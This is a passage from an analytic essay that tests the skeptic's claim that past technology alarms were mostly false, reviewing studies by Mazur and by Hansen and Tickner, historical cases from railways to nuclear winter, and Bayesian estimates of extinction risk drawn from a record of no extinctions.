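To test the skeptic's prediction, a researcher would have to collect the warnings first and look up the outcomes afterwards. She would choose her sources in advance, perhaps certain newspapers and scientific journals over a fixed period, and take all their warnings about new technologies, or a random sample. She would record who gave each warning, what harm they predicted and by when. Other people would then use rules agreed beforehand to sort the warnings into harms that occurred, harms that people averted, false alarms and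 undecided cases. Averted harms need a separate category because otherwise a danger like the Y2K bug, which programmers spent years fixing, could be counted as a false alarm.

The closest attempt is *True Warnings and False Alarms*, by the sociologist Allan Mazur. According to his grant abstract on Grantome, he wanted to find features that distinguish true warnings from false ones early on. He took his cases from a 1977 collection by Edward Lawless, who had chosen them because they were publicly controversial, and judged them decades later by what scientists had learned since. His list is therefore much less exposed to selection on the outcome than the skeptics' lists are.

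Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* examined 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971 about health risks. According to J. W. Anderson's review in *Resources*, Mazur judged 18 of them (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. If the 31 cases were a random sample, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, so we can't tell whether most were valid. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such alarms are nearly always false.

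The cases were not a random sample, however. Lawless's team found more than 200 episodes in which news about technology worried part of the public, and studied 45 of them in detail. The team meant these to be representative but did not closely follow any specific criteria in choosing them. It left out transport accidents, industrial fires and most hazards at work, and could not include dangers that the press never reported. The count is also about health scares, and the share of valid warnings among those may differ from the share among warnings of extinction.

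Mazur's comparison of different kinds of warning may be more useful than the total. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health threats. Hyped warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. If the same held for AI, skeptics couldn't infer from the hype that the warnings are false, and an open letter would deserve less weight than a research finding. As Anderson pointed out, these are only odds. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT proved true even though she was writing as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers had just lived through other scares.

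Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked the skeptics' own examples. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they identified 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a risk that didn't exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later account by Hansen and Tickner, explains that a case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity didn't pose it. Four cases met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

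Four out of 88 isn't the rate at which alarms are false. Someone had already called each of the 88 cases a mistake, so they weren't a sample of alarms in general. Some also failed the test for a false alarm only because no regulator had acted. These included the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which are what a skeptic means by a false alarm.

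Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, complained that Hansen and his colleagues had classified highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they had treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the risks of dioxin were real. If Cox is right, some of the supposedly real risks belong with the undecided ones. Even so, a published list of false alarms can evidently contain many items that no one has shown to be false.

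People on both sides have compiled lists of past warnings. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* includes only unfounded scares. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* cover mostly warnings that nobody acted on. The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but say that no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner conclude from their review of 88 cases that needless regulation is rare compared with failure to act. They may be right, but neither their cases nor the agency's are a suitable sample for comparing how often the two occur.

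In a passage he contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about "doomsday prophets", Will Petillo restricts the list to predictions of doom that a large share of the relevant experts supported. Of the four he thinks of, he counts the Malthusian crisis, in which population outgrows the food supply, as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real or probably real dangers that people wholly or mostly averted. He concludes that we should assume by default that the danger from AI is real too. Restricting the list by expert support is reasonable, because it can be done without looking at outcomes and because Mazur found that the source of a warning matters. But four cases that Petillo admits he recalled from memory can't support a default presumption. The rest of the post is more cautious and treats failed prophecies as a valid but weak reason for doubt, which should give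 way to evidence about AI itself.

### Alarms as testimony

Skeptics can also rely on Landau-Taylor's argument about the social causes of alarm. He wrote in Palladium that the demand for technological apocalypses seems to be much greater than the supply.

On this view an alarm is a kind of testimony, and its value as evidence depends on whether the witness would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. A smoke detector that sounds whenever anyone makes toast is still useful if it is more likely to sound when the house is on fire than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is the rate at which people raise alarms over dangerous technologies divided by the rate for safe ones.

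Suppose that 2% of new technologies are dangerous, and that people raise alarms about 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe, so there are 18 true alarms and 882 false ones. The chance of danger after an alarm is 18 in 900, or 2%, the same as before the alarm. If people instead raised alarms about only 30% of the safe technologies, there would be 294 false alarms and still 18 true ones, and the chance of danger after an alarm would be 18 in 312, or about 5.8%.

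In both versions nearly all the alarms are false, 98% of them when an alarm is worthless as evidence and 94% when it nearly triples the chance of danger. That difference would be hard to notice from reading old newspapers. Even a large, unbiased collection of false alarms is therefore compatible with alarms being informative, as long as dangerous technologies are rare. To find out how informative alarms are, we would need to know how often safe technologies caused no alarm, and nobody collects those cases.

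If alarms are worthless as evidence, a person who hears one should keep their earlier estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous, whether that was 2% or 30%. An alarm would be a reason to lower the estimate only if people raised alarms more often over safe technologies than over dangerous ones. If they raised alarms over 90% of safe technologies and half of dangerous ones, an alarm would lower a 2% estimate to about 1.1%. Landau-Taylor's history gives no reason to think that people behave this way, and he doesn't claim that they do.

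He offers some support for the view that the two rates are similar. Fear of cobalt bombs, which would have spread long-lived radioactive fallout, lasted a decade or two though nobody ever built one, while engineered pandemics never caused comparable public anxiety. Popular fear, at least, doesn't seem to follow danger very closely. But if alarms aren't evidence of how dangerous a technology is, neither is their absence. So by Landau-Taylor's own reasoning, if people tire of worrying about AI in the 2040s, that won't show that it was safe.

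The number of people who share a fear can also mislead. If ten experts reached the same view independently, and each was three times as likely to hold it if the danger were real, their agreement would multiply the odds of danger by 3^10, or nearly 60,000. If nine of them had trusted the tenth, it would multiply the odds by only three. Most real cases lie in between. Landau-Taylor's account of activists and journalists passing on the same few scenarios suggests that much of the public agreement about AI is closer to the second case. The same caution applies to the many people who say that AI will be fine.

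### Whether people panic or ignore danger

Psychological biases could lead people to panic about new things, but they could also lead people to ignore dangers until it is too late. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* attributes fear of new technology to a dislike of uncertainty and to status quo bias, the tendency to overvalue what one already has. But once a technology is part of everyday life, status quo bias should make people reluctant to give it up, even when evidence of harm appears. The essay's examples of public skepticism include climate change, where much of the skepticism has been about whether the danger is real. Alexander says that for any bias, someone can always propose an opposite one, and that deciding which to correct for is the original problem over again.

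How much more common one mistake is than the other also depends partly on how many technologies are safe. The rate of panic is the share of safe technologies that people raise an alarm about, and the rate of neglect is the share of dangerous ones that they fail to act on. In the example with 294 false alarms, people failed to act on only 2 of the 20 dangerous technologies, so false alarms outnumbered missed dangers by 147 to 1. That is mostly because there were 49 times as many safe technologies as dangerous ones. If half of the 1,000 technologies had been dangerous and the rates of panic and neglect had been the same, there would have been 150 false alarms and 50 missed dangers, a ratio of 3 to 1.

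A sample of alarms can't show how often people neglect dangers, because it leaves out dangers that nobody warned about. To measure that, a researcher would have to start with the technologies themselves, perhaps every new class of product that came on the market in certain years. She would identify those that did serious harm, or would have without countermeasures, then search the records for warnings and for what people did about them. She would need to separate dangers that nobody noticed from those that people noticed but did nothing about, since better research might prevent only the first kind.

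Even this survey would have gaps. Some harms take decades to appear, and Hansen and Tickner could not settle roughly a third of their cases after an extensive search of the scientific literature. The rates may also change over time. According to Mazur (1996), many Americans had become so afraid of chemicals and radiation by the 1980s that commentators spoke of "chemophobia", and he doubted that growing scientific knowledge alone could explain the fear. A rate of panic measured in the 1980s might be a poor guide to the 1950s or the 2020s.

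## What past alarms claimed and what happened

Both sides argue from particular cases because there is no unbiased sample of past alarms. They tend to mention each case in a word or two, as if everyone agreed on what had happened, though often people don't. Listing cases this briefly also makes different kinds of prediction look alike, such as the fear that trains would suffocate their passengers and the fear that a particle accelerator would swallow the Earth.

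Many warnings are conditional. A warning that a machine would destroy the world if anyone built it isn't wrong just because nobody built it. Likewise, a warning that computers will fail unless programmers repair them isn't wrong if the programmers did the repairs. We know that such a warning was mistaken only when its condition is met and the harm doesn't follow.

The sixteen cases below come up in these arguments or are relevant to them. They are famous cases, not a representative sample, so the proportion with each outcome is not a reliable guide to alarms in general.

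| Case | Who warned, and whether they worked on the technology | Predicted harm and mechanism | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 19th century | Doctors and the press; no | Local: speed and jolting would suffocate passengers or drive them mad | Improved signals and brakes | Fatal crashes, but not the feared illnesses |
| Electricity, 1880s | Thomas Edison, who sold a rival system, and the New York public | Local: electrocution by high-voltage current | Buried wires, safety standards | Deaths, then a much safer supply |
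| Coffee houses, 1670s | Charles II and his ministers; no | Political: conversation would breed sedition | A ban, which the king withdrew | Coffee houses did play a part in revolutions |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | A few outsiders; no | Extinction: a tiny black hole would swallow the Earth | Physicists reviewed the danger | Nothing |
| Air war, 1930s | Politicians, no; military planners, yes | Mass death and the end of civilization: bombing of cities | Failed disarmament talks, then shelters and evacuation | Mass death on a smaller scale than planners expected |
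| Overpopulation, 1968 | A biologist; no | Mass death: population would outrun food in the 1970s | New crops, birth control | Much smaller famines |
| Limits to growth, 1972 | Computer modellers; no | Collapse before 2100 if growth continued unchanged | Pollution laws, new supplies | No collapse so far |
| "Grey goo", 1986 | The technology's main advocate; yes | Extinction: self-copying machines would consume living things | Very little | Nobody built the machines |
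| Y2K, 1990s | Programmers; yes | Widespread breakdown: software stored years as two digits | Years of repairs | Minor faults |
| Ozone depletion, 1974 | Atmospheric chemists; no | Mass harm: lost ozone would let in ultraviolet light | A treaty and a phase-out | Serious thinning, then slow recovery |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists; yes | Possible outbreaks: altered bacteria might escape | A pause, then containment rules | No known outbreak |
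| Nuclear war, from 1945 | Physicists, some of whom had built the bomb | Mass death or extinction: blast, fire and fallout | Deterrence, treaties | No nuclear attack since 1945 |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Atmospheric scientists; no | Global famine: soot from burning cities would block sunlight | Arms reductions, for several reasons | Untested and disputed |
| Asbestos, 1898 | Factory inspectors; no | Lung disease from dust | Little for decades | Very many deaths |
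| Leaded petrol, 1920s | Physiologists and doctors; no | Gradual poisoning of the public | Little until the 1970s | Widespread harm, especially to children |
| Tobacco, 1950 | Medical researchers; no | Lung cancer | Slow regulation, which makers resisted | Many millions of deaths |

### Railways, electricity and coffee houses

The best-known alarms are the least relevant to catastrophe. Techdirt's *New Book Highlights How Technology Isn't Killing Society* (2010) gives a typical list of fears about the railways. Nineteenth-century Britons feared that engines would blight crops, terrify livestock and asphyxiate anyone who travelled faster than 20 miles an hour. Even if all of that had come true, the harm would have been limited to poor harvests and the failure of passenger rail.

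Trains were dangerous, but mostly in more ordinary ways than people had feared. One killed the politician William Huskisson on the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and crashes killed many more people before engineers improved brakes and signals.

The danger people feared from electricity was also real. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a wire above a New York street and died in front of a crowd, and New Yorkers demanded that companies put the cables underground. Edison had already been campaigning against alternating current, which his competitor George Westinghouse sold, and his side electrocuted animals in public to show that it was dangerous. He understood the technology as well as anyone and had money in direct current, but he also seems to have believed what he said. Alternating current could kill people, as he claimed, but he was wrong to think that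 this made it unsuitable for homes.

People who warned about new technologies were often right about what would change. If they were wrong, it was about whether the change would be worth having. Tom Wheeler's *With new technology challenges, remember we've been here before* quotes a sixteenth-century Vicar of Croydon who told his parishioners that "we must root out printing or printing will root us out". Wheeler sees the same complaint in objections to the internet. But the vicar had a point, because England left the Roman church for good within the century, and printed Bibles and pamphlets contributed a good deal to the break. Techdirt reprints an old forecast that the phonograph would replace libraries with "vast storehouses of bottled authors", which is a fair description of audiobooks. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought, correctly, that they bred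 opposition.

Most people now think that printing and coffee were worth the trouble, but a Catholic vicar or a Stuart king would have had good reason to disagree, so it is misleading to call these false alarms. These cases give some support to a milder claim, that societies adjust to upheavals and later approve of them, and someone who expects AI to be disruptive but welcome can fairly cite them. They are not evidence of how often predictions of ruin fail, because nobody was predicting ruin.

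### The Large Hadron Collider

The alarm over the Large Hadron Collider was at least about extinction. A man in Hawaii with a physics minor and a career in nuclear medicine sued to stop the machine months before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started it in 2008. He thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried that it would cause earthquakes or open a portal to hell.

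Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. This was a strong answer because it didn't depend on knowing exactly how a tiny black hole would behave. The collider then ran for years without causing the predicted harm.

Skeptics can fairly cite this case as a false alarm about the end of the world. But the people who understood the machine had looked into the danger and agreed there was none, so the case mainly supports trusting specialists over outsiders when the specialists agree and can explain why. AI specialists have reached no such agreement.

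### Disasters that specialists predicted

Skeptics would have a stronger argument if they cited disasters that well-informed people wrongly predicted. They seldom mention the predictions about air war, for example. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and that air power would do more of the damage than any other force. British planners were nearly as pessimistic. In 1937 they expected a German air offensive to kill about 600,000 people in its first sixty days. Bombing killed around 60,000 British civilians in the entire war.

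Air-raid shelters and evacuation must have saved some of those predicted to die, but they can't account for a tenfold error in a forecast that covered only two months. Planners had extrapolated from a few raids in the previous war and assumed that cities would break down under attack. The war that Baldwin's prediction depended on did come, and air forces did all they could to destroy cities, but civilization survived. His warning was still much better than the ones about trains, because the bombing of cities later killed hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan.

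*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, is the clearest failure in the table. It opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich's research was on butterflies, but an agronomist and a retired diplomat had made a similar forecast a year earlier in *Famine 1975!*. The famines of the 1970s killed several million people at most, and war and government policy caused many of those deaths. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968.

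Ehrlich's defenders can't easily call this an averted harm, because he had said that nothing could avert it. He was wrong mainly because farmers were already planting better crops. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues had bred short, high-yielding wheat years before, and India had a record harvest in the year the book appeared. Birth rates also fell, partly because governments shared Ehrlich's fears, but too slowly to explain why the 1970s passed without mass starvation. The same fears led some governments to do terrible things. In the mid-1970s, India sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure.

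*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a harder case because people often misremember its forecast. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Dennis Meadows built a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and ran it under different assumptions. In the standard run, growth continued until resources became too costly to extract, and then industry and population collapsed some time before 2100. The team concluded that if trends didn't change, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, which means by 2072.

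The Palladium essay counts the book among many failed prophecies and says it predicted that the world would run out of inputs such as aluminium and chromium. The book did use chromium as an example, but it calculated that known reserves would last another 95 years if consumption kept growing. It also printed a table in which known reserves of gold and some other metals would run out within a decade or two under the same assumption. Companies kept finding more, and people have mocked those figures ever since. Economists had objected at the time that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less or switch to something else. They have been right about metals and fuels so far.

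The controls of the 1970s are part of the reason the pollution trend did not continue. The book was probably too pessimistic about resources, but it may have been right about what unregulated pollution would do. It is too early to judge its main forecast. The absence of collapse in 2026 doesn't prove that there won't be one in 2070, so the book can't yet be counted as a plain false alarm.

Eric Drexler, the leading promoter of molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom), warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that devices able to copy themselves might escape and consume every living thing, a scenario known as "grey goo". Around 2005, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology predicted that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in about ten years and asked for a single international body to control it. By then, Drexler was saying that nobody needed to build machines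 that could copy themselves outside a factory.

Self-copying nanomachines haven't arrived. Some scientists, notably the chemist Richard Smalley, had argued that they couldn't work, and the engineering has proved enormously difficult at the very least. Efforts to prevent them played no part. Skeptics can fairly point out that the predicted timing was wrong, especially since Drexler, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who took nanotechnology seriously went on to write about the dangers of AI, though Drexler has been much more moderate about AI than Yudkowsky. But because the machines don't exist, nobody has found out what they would do.

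### Y2K, ozone and recombinant DNA

To tell an averted harm from a false alarm, we need some idea of what would have happened without the precautions. One way is to look for places or times where people took fewer precautions.

Ozone depletion is the best example of averted harm because the damage had begun before governments did much about it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which led to the end of nearly all CFC production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), citing the UN Environment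 Programme, put the benefit at 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided. Those totals come from models and could be well off, but the chemistry and the hole are not in doubt.

Y2K is a less clear case. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. The people who maintained the software raised the alarm and spent much of the 1990s checking and rewriting old code. Both the problem and the remedy were plain. Governments shared methods through an International Y2K Cooperation Center, and the United States and Russia worked together to keep a glitch in either country's early-warning system from starting a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000 there were only small faults.

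Many people concluded that Y2K had never been a problem. The programmers who had fixed it were understandably annoyed, since they had found actual failures in testing. Skeptics have a better argument in the fact that countries such as Italy and Russia did far less and got through almost as easily. The comparison is imperfect because those countries depended less on computers and used a lot of software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. Still, it suggests that the worst public fears, of aircraft falling out of the sky and power grids collapsing everywhere, would not have come true even with much less work. The repairs probably prevented a lot of expensive trouble, but not a catastrophe.

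Scientists were most careful about their own work in the case of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, because bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. The next year about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The rules included using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory.

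No outbreak followed, even after regulators began relaxing the rules within a few years and laboratories all over the world took up recombinant DNA techniques. That is fairly good evidence that most of these experiments had posed little danger to begin with, and many of the scientists came to think so. Berg's group had said that they didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, and had asked for time to find out. They had not forecast a disaster, so Asilomar is not a failed prediction, though a skeptic might count it as a false alarm.

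### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb were among the first to warn that it could destroy civilization, and some thought it could cause human extinction. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. Deterrence, treaties and luck all contributed, though historians disagree about how much. The warning was about the effects of a large nuclear war, which hasn't happened, so the warning remains untested.

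Nuclear winter is the part of this story that skeptics most often call a false alarm. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that burning cities would send so much soot into the stratosphere that sunlight would dim, temperatures would fall sharply and harvests would fail around the world. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that activist scientists invented most of the nuclear winter models and that the models "have not held up well to empirical verification". He cites the smoke from oil wells that burned in the 1991 Gulf War, which did not rise as high as predicted, and the smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017, which reached the stratosphere but cleared faster than the models implied.

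The most authoritative recent assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), is less dismissive. The US Congress commissioned the report, which follows the chain of causes from the choice of targets to fires, soot, climate, crops and society, and finds large uncertainties at each link. Nobody knows very well how much of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise or how quickly rain would wash it out. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout.

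Some of its findings support the skeptics. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than now exist. Some also assumed that countries would fire everything they had, when about half is more likely. The committee's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases.

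But smaller arsenals don't settle whether a nuclear war would cause severe cooling. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers who returned to the subject after 2007 modelled a war between the United States and Russia with reduced stockpiles, and still found cooling at least as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age. Existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet substantially, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

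Landau-Taylor's two tests are relevant to that disagreement but don't resolve it. The Gulf War result is evidence against the idea that any big fire will send smoke into the stratosphere, though those fires were in oil fields, not cities. The Canadian smoke did reach the stratosphere, which supports one part of the theory, even if its quick disappearance weakens another. The National Academies also cite evidence that intense fires can push material that high.

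His complaint about activists could also be made about the doubters. According to Ross, scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt them. Ross plainly sympathises with the civilians, but he accepts that the uncertainties are real. In the 1980s Edward Teller, Sagan's opponent at one of the weapons laboratories, said there were too many unknowns to be sure, though he didn't directly deny that the climate might cool. Roughly the same uncertainty remains today. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

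Landau-Taylor is right that experts have not agreed that nuclear weapons would destroy civilization, but wrong to imply that they have largely discarded nuclear winter. Ehrlich helped organise the campaign to publicise nuclear winter, and readers who remember *The Population Bomb* may be inclined to discount the theory because of his involvement, but the atmospheric physics has to be judged on its own evidence.

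### Dangers that people ignored or denied

Early warnings about several dangers were correct, but hardly anyone acted on them. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999.

Leaded petrol is worse in some ways because the warnings were so public. In 1924 workers making the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery became delirious, and five died. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the population so gradually that nobody would notice. American officials held a conference, investigated briefly and let sales continue. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A chapter in the European Environment Agency's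 2013 volume covers this history.

In 1950, British and American researchers published strong evidence linking tobacco to lung cancer, and tobacco companies spent decades disputing it. According to a summary of the 2013 volume on PreventionWeb, some firms in its case studies hid or ignored evidence of risk, scientists sometimes played down dangers under pressure from vested interests, and five of the stories show the benefits of a quick response.

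These cases contradict the view that people always overreact to technology. They also weaken the adaptation argument, because institutions corrected the faults only after huge numbers of people had died and, in the case of asbestos, a century had passed. However, none of the three threatened civilization, and all of them harmed people slowly enough for researchers to count the victims and for governments to change course. They are evidence that societies can neglect real dangers, but they don't show whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

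### The eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2013 volume also contains Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 supposed false alarms. To find cases, they searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of books.

For each case, they looked up the conclusions of international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there was no international review, they used national reviews, and if there were none of those, scientific journals. They usually refused to call a case a false alarm if experts disagreed about it. The list at the end of their chapter divides as follows.

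| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine, the Dalkon Shield |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Acting on one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
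| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, corn blight |

A book published in 1994 listed ozone depletion as a groundless scare, twenty years after Molina and Rowland's paper and seven years after the Montreal Protocol. Anyone who relied on such books to count false alarms would have wrongly included ozone depletion, one of the clearest examples of a true alarm.

Skeptics would contest the entry on nuclear power most. They say fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the construction of new American reactors and left the country burning coal instead. Hansen and Tickner answer that the decline had started earlier, for financial reasons. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. This is a good answer about the cause of the decline, but it doesn't show that the fear was proportionate to the danger.

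The four genuine false alarms were reasonable at the time. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of the soldiers died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some of them died from its side effects, and the epidemic never came. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists learned only later that the mechanism doesn't seem to operate in humans. The corn blight returned in 1971, as the Department of Agriculture had expected, but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

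Two of the four alarms were about diseases, flu and blight, rather than technologies. The other two were about a sweetener and a way of preserving food. Nobody expected any of them to end civilization, though officials who planned for swine flu feared mass death.

Some entries support Cox's complaint about doubtful risks. Monosodium glutamate is listed among the 28 real risks, although food regulators generally regard it as safe in normal amounts. The uncertain category has the same problem, because a very demanding standard of proof will keep a harmless product there for a long time. Mobile phones were in that category in 2013, and larger studies since have mostly found no link with brain cancer.

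The cases in which no regulator acted include both the false alarm about the MMR vaccine and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. Counting all of these cases and all the uncertain ones as false alarms would raise the total from 4 to 47, just over half the list, but that would be an overcount because the Dalkon Shield did real harm.

The chapter acknowledges that sorting the cases involved judgment and that other researchers might classify them differently. It also appeared in a series that argues for precaution. I still prefer its list to an unsorted one, but it is weak evidence in an argument about extinction.

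### How many cases support the skeptics

A writer on an online forum proposed a better resource, a spreadsheet of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. It would include whether several people who worked on the technology had thought it dangerous, and whether their reasoning could have survived scrutiny at the time. The writer had asked around and found no such spreadsheet, and suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile one within a couple of months. Nobody appears to have built it. The closest alternatives are the 88 cases here and Mazur's 31 warnings, both mainly about health and the environment.

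The skeptics' best evidence in the table so far is the four disasters that specialists predicted but that did not happen. The predictions about overpopulation and air war clearly failed, and they should make anyone wary of confident experts who extrapolate from a trend. The other two cases are less clear, because the deadline for *The Limits to Growth* is still decades away and nobody ever built the machines that were supposed to turn the world into grey goo. A skeptic who counts requests for caution as predictions could add Asilomar as a fifth case.

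Neither of the clear failures was a prediction of extinction. The collider alarm is the only extinction alarm in the table that has been tested, and specialists had rejected it from the start. A fuller search might find others. The closest example from specialists themselves was never a public alarm. In 1942 Teller, then working on the theory of the atomic bomb, wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not, and three years later they tested the bomb.

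## How much a record without extinction shows, and who bears the burden of proof

No invention has wiped out humanity. A skeptic could rely on that fact alone, without settling the disputes about coffee, Y2K and nuclear winter. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how much it should reassure us about the next dangerous invention.

### What a clean record implies

Suppose that every invention people could reasonably have feared had the same unknown chance of causing human extinction. Before looking at history, we have some spread of belief about what that chance is. Statisticians often describe such a spread with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. In effect they start with a imaginary extinctions and b imaginary survivals, and then add the real cases. If there have been N threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is the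 number of imaginary extinctions divided by the number of all cases, real and imaginary:

a / (a + b + N)

Freitas-Groff, whose reference classes include threatening inventions of the past, set both parameters to one half. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior, and it is a common choice for someone who wants to assume as little as possible. The formula becomes:

0.5 / (1 + N) = 1 / (2N + 2)

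He counted past inventions in three ways. First, he picked out from a timeline of historic inventions those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction, and grouped them into distinct categories. Second, he counted the inventions individually. Third, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have worried him. His results are for extinction within fifty years of an invention, and solving for N gives the number of cases behind each result.

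| What he counted | Cases without extinction (N) | His estimate, 1/(2N + 2) | Laplace's rule, 1/(N + 2) | His upper figure, 1 − 0.01^(1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of invention | About 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Single inventions | About 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Estimate from today's technologies | About 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 49% |

The fourth column uses an older rule, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He set a and b to one, which makes every possible chance equally likely at the start. This nearly doubles the estimates, although both rules are supposed to represent ignorance.

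The upper figures come from a different calculation. If each invention has a chance r of causing extinction, the chance of surviving N inventions is (1 − r)^N. Freitas-Groff set this chance to 1% and solved for r. With nine categories of invention, r is 40%. The record is therefore good evidence against a rate of 40% or more, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 10%, because humanity would survive nine such inventions 39% of the time.

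Freitas-Groff labels these figures 99th percentiles, but the probability that the true rate is above 40% isn't necessarily 1%, because it also depends on what we believed before looking at the record.

A skeptic would need 499 cases for this method to yield a chance of 0.1%, because 1/(2N + 2) equals 1/1,000 when N is 499. Laplace's rule would require 998 cases. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% as firmly as nine cases rule out 40% would take about 4,600. Freitas-Groff's longest list has about 81 inventions, and it is hard to believe that anyone could find 499 that a sensible observer might have expected to end humanity.

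### How much depends on the starting assumption

Freitas-Groff warns that the extinction estimates "depend heavily on the prior". The two parameters of his prior add up to one, so it has the weight of a single case. With that weight, nine cases without extinction divide any starting probability by ten. A person who starts at 50% ends at 5%, and one who starts at 1% ends at 0.1%.

Even the division by ten depends on how firmly people hold their starting belief. If someone starts at 50% and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on a hundred earlier cases, nine real cases without extinction lower the estimate only to about 46%. So a skeptic who concludes from the clean record that the chance of extinction is negligible is relying mostly on a low starting estimate. That estimate may be reasonable, but the skeptic has to defend it on grounds other than the record.

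Freitas-Groff himself thinks 50% is too high a starting point, because it ignores everything else we know, including that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years. He therefore suggests that his extinction figures for inventions should perhaps be treated as an upper bound on what a reference class can support. He doesn't mean that the danger from AI must be lower than that. He told a reader that the exercise had made him think extinction less likely than before, but that his final estimates were still higher than the figures in his report.

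Someone who knows nothing about whether AI will destroy humanity can also reach different probabilities depending on how they divide up the question. Asked directly, they might say 50%. But if destruction requires four separate safeguards to fail, and they give each an even chance of failing, the chance of disaster is one in sixteen, or about 6%, provided the failures are independent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a model of this type, in which a disaster has to get through several layers of protection, and argues that for someone with no reason to favour any possibility, the probability of disaster is higher than it first appears because of how the layers are related. If one failure makes the next more likely, for instance, multiplying four halves understates the danger.

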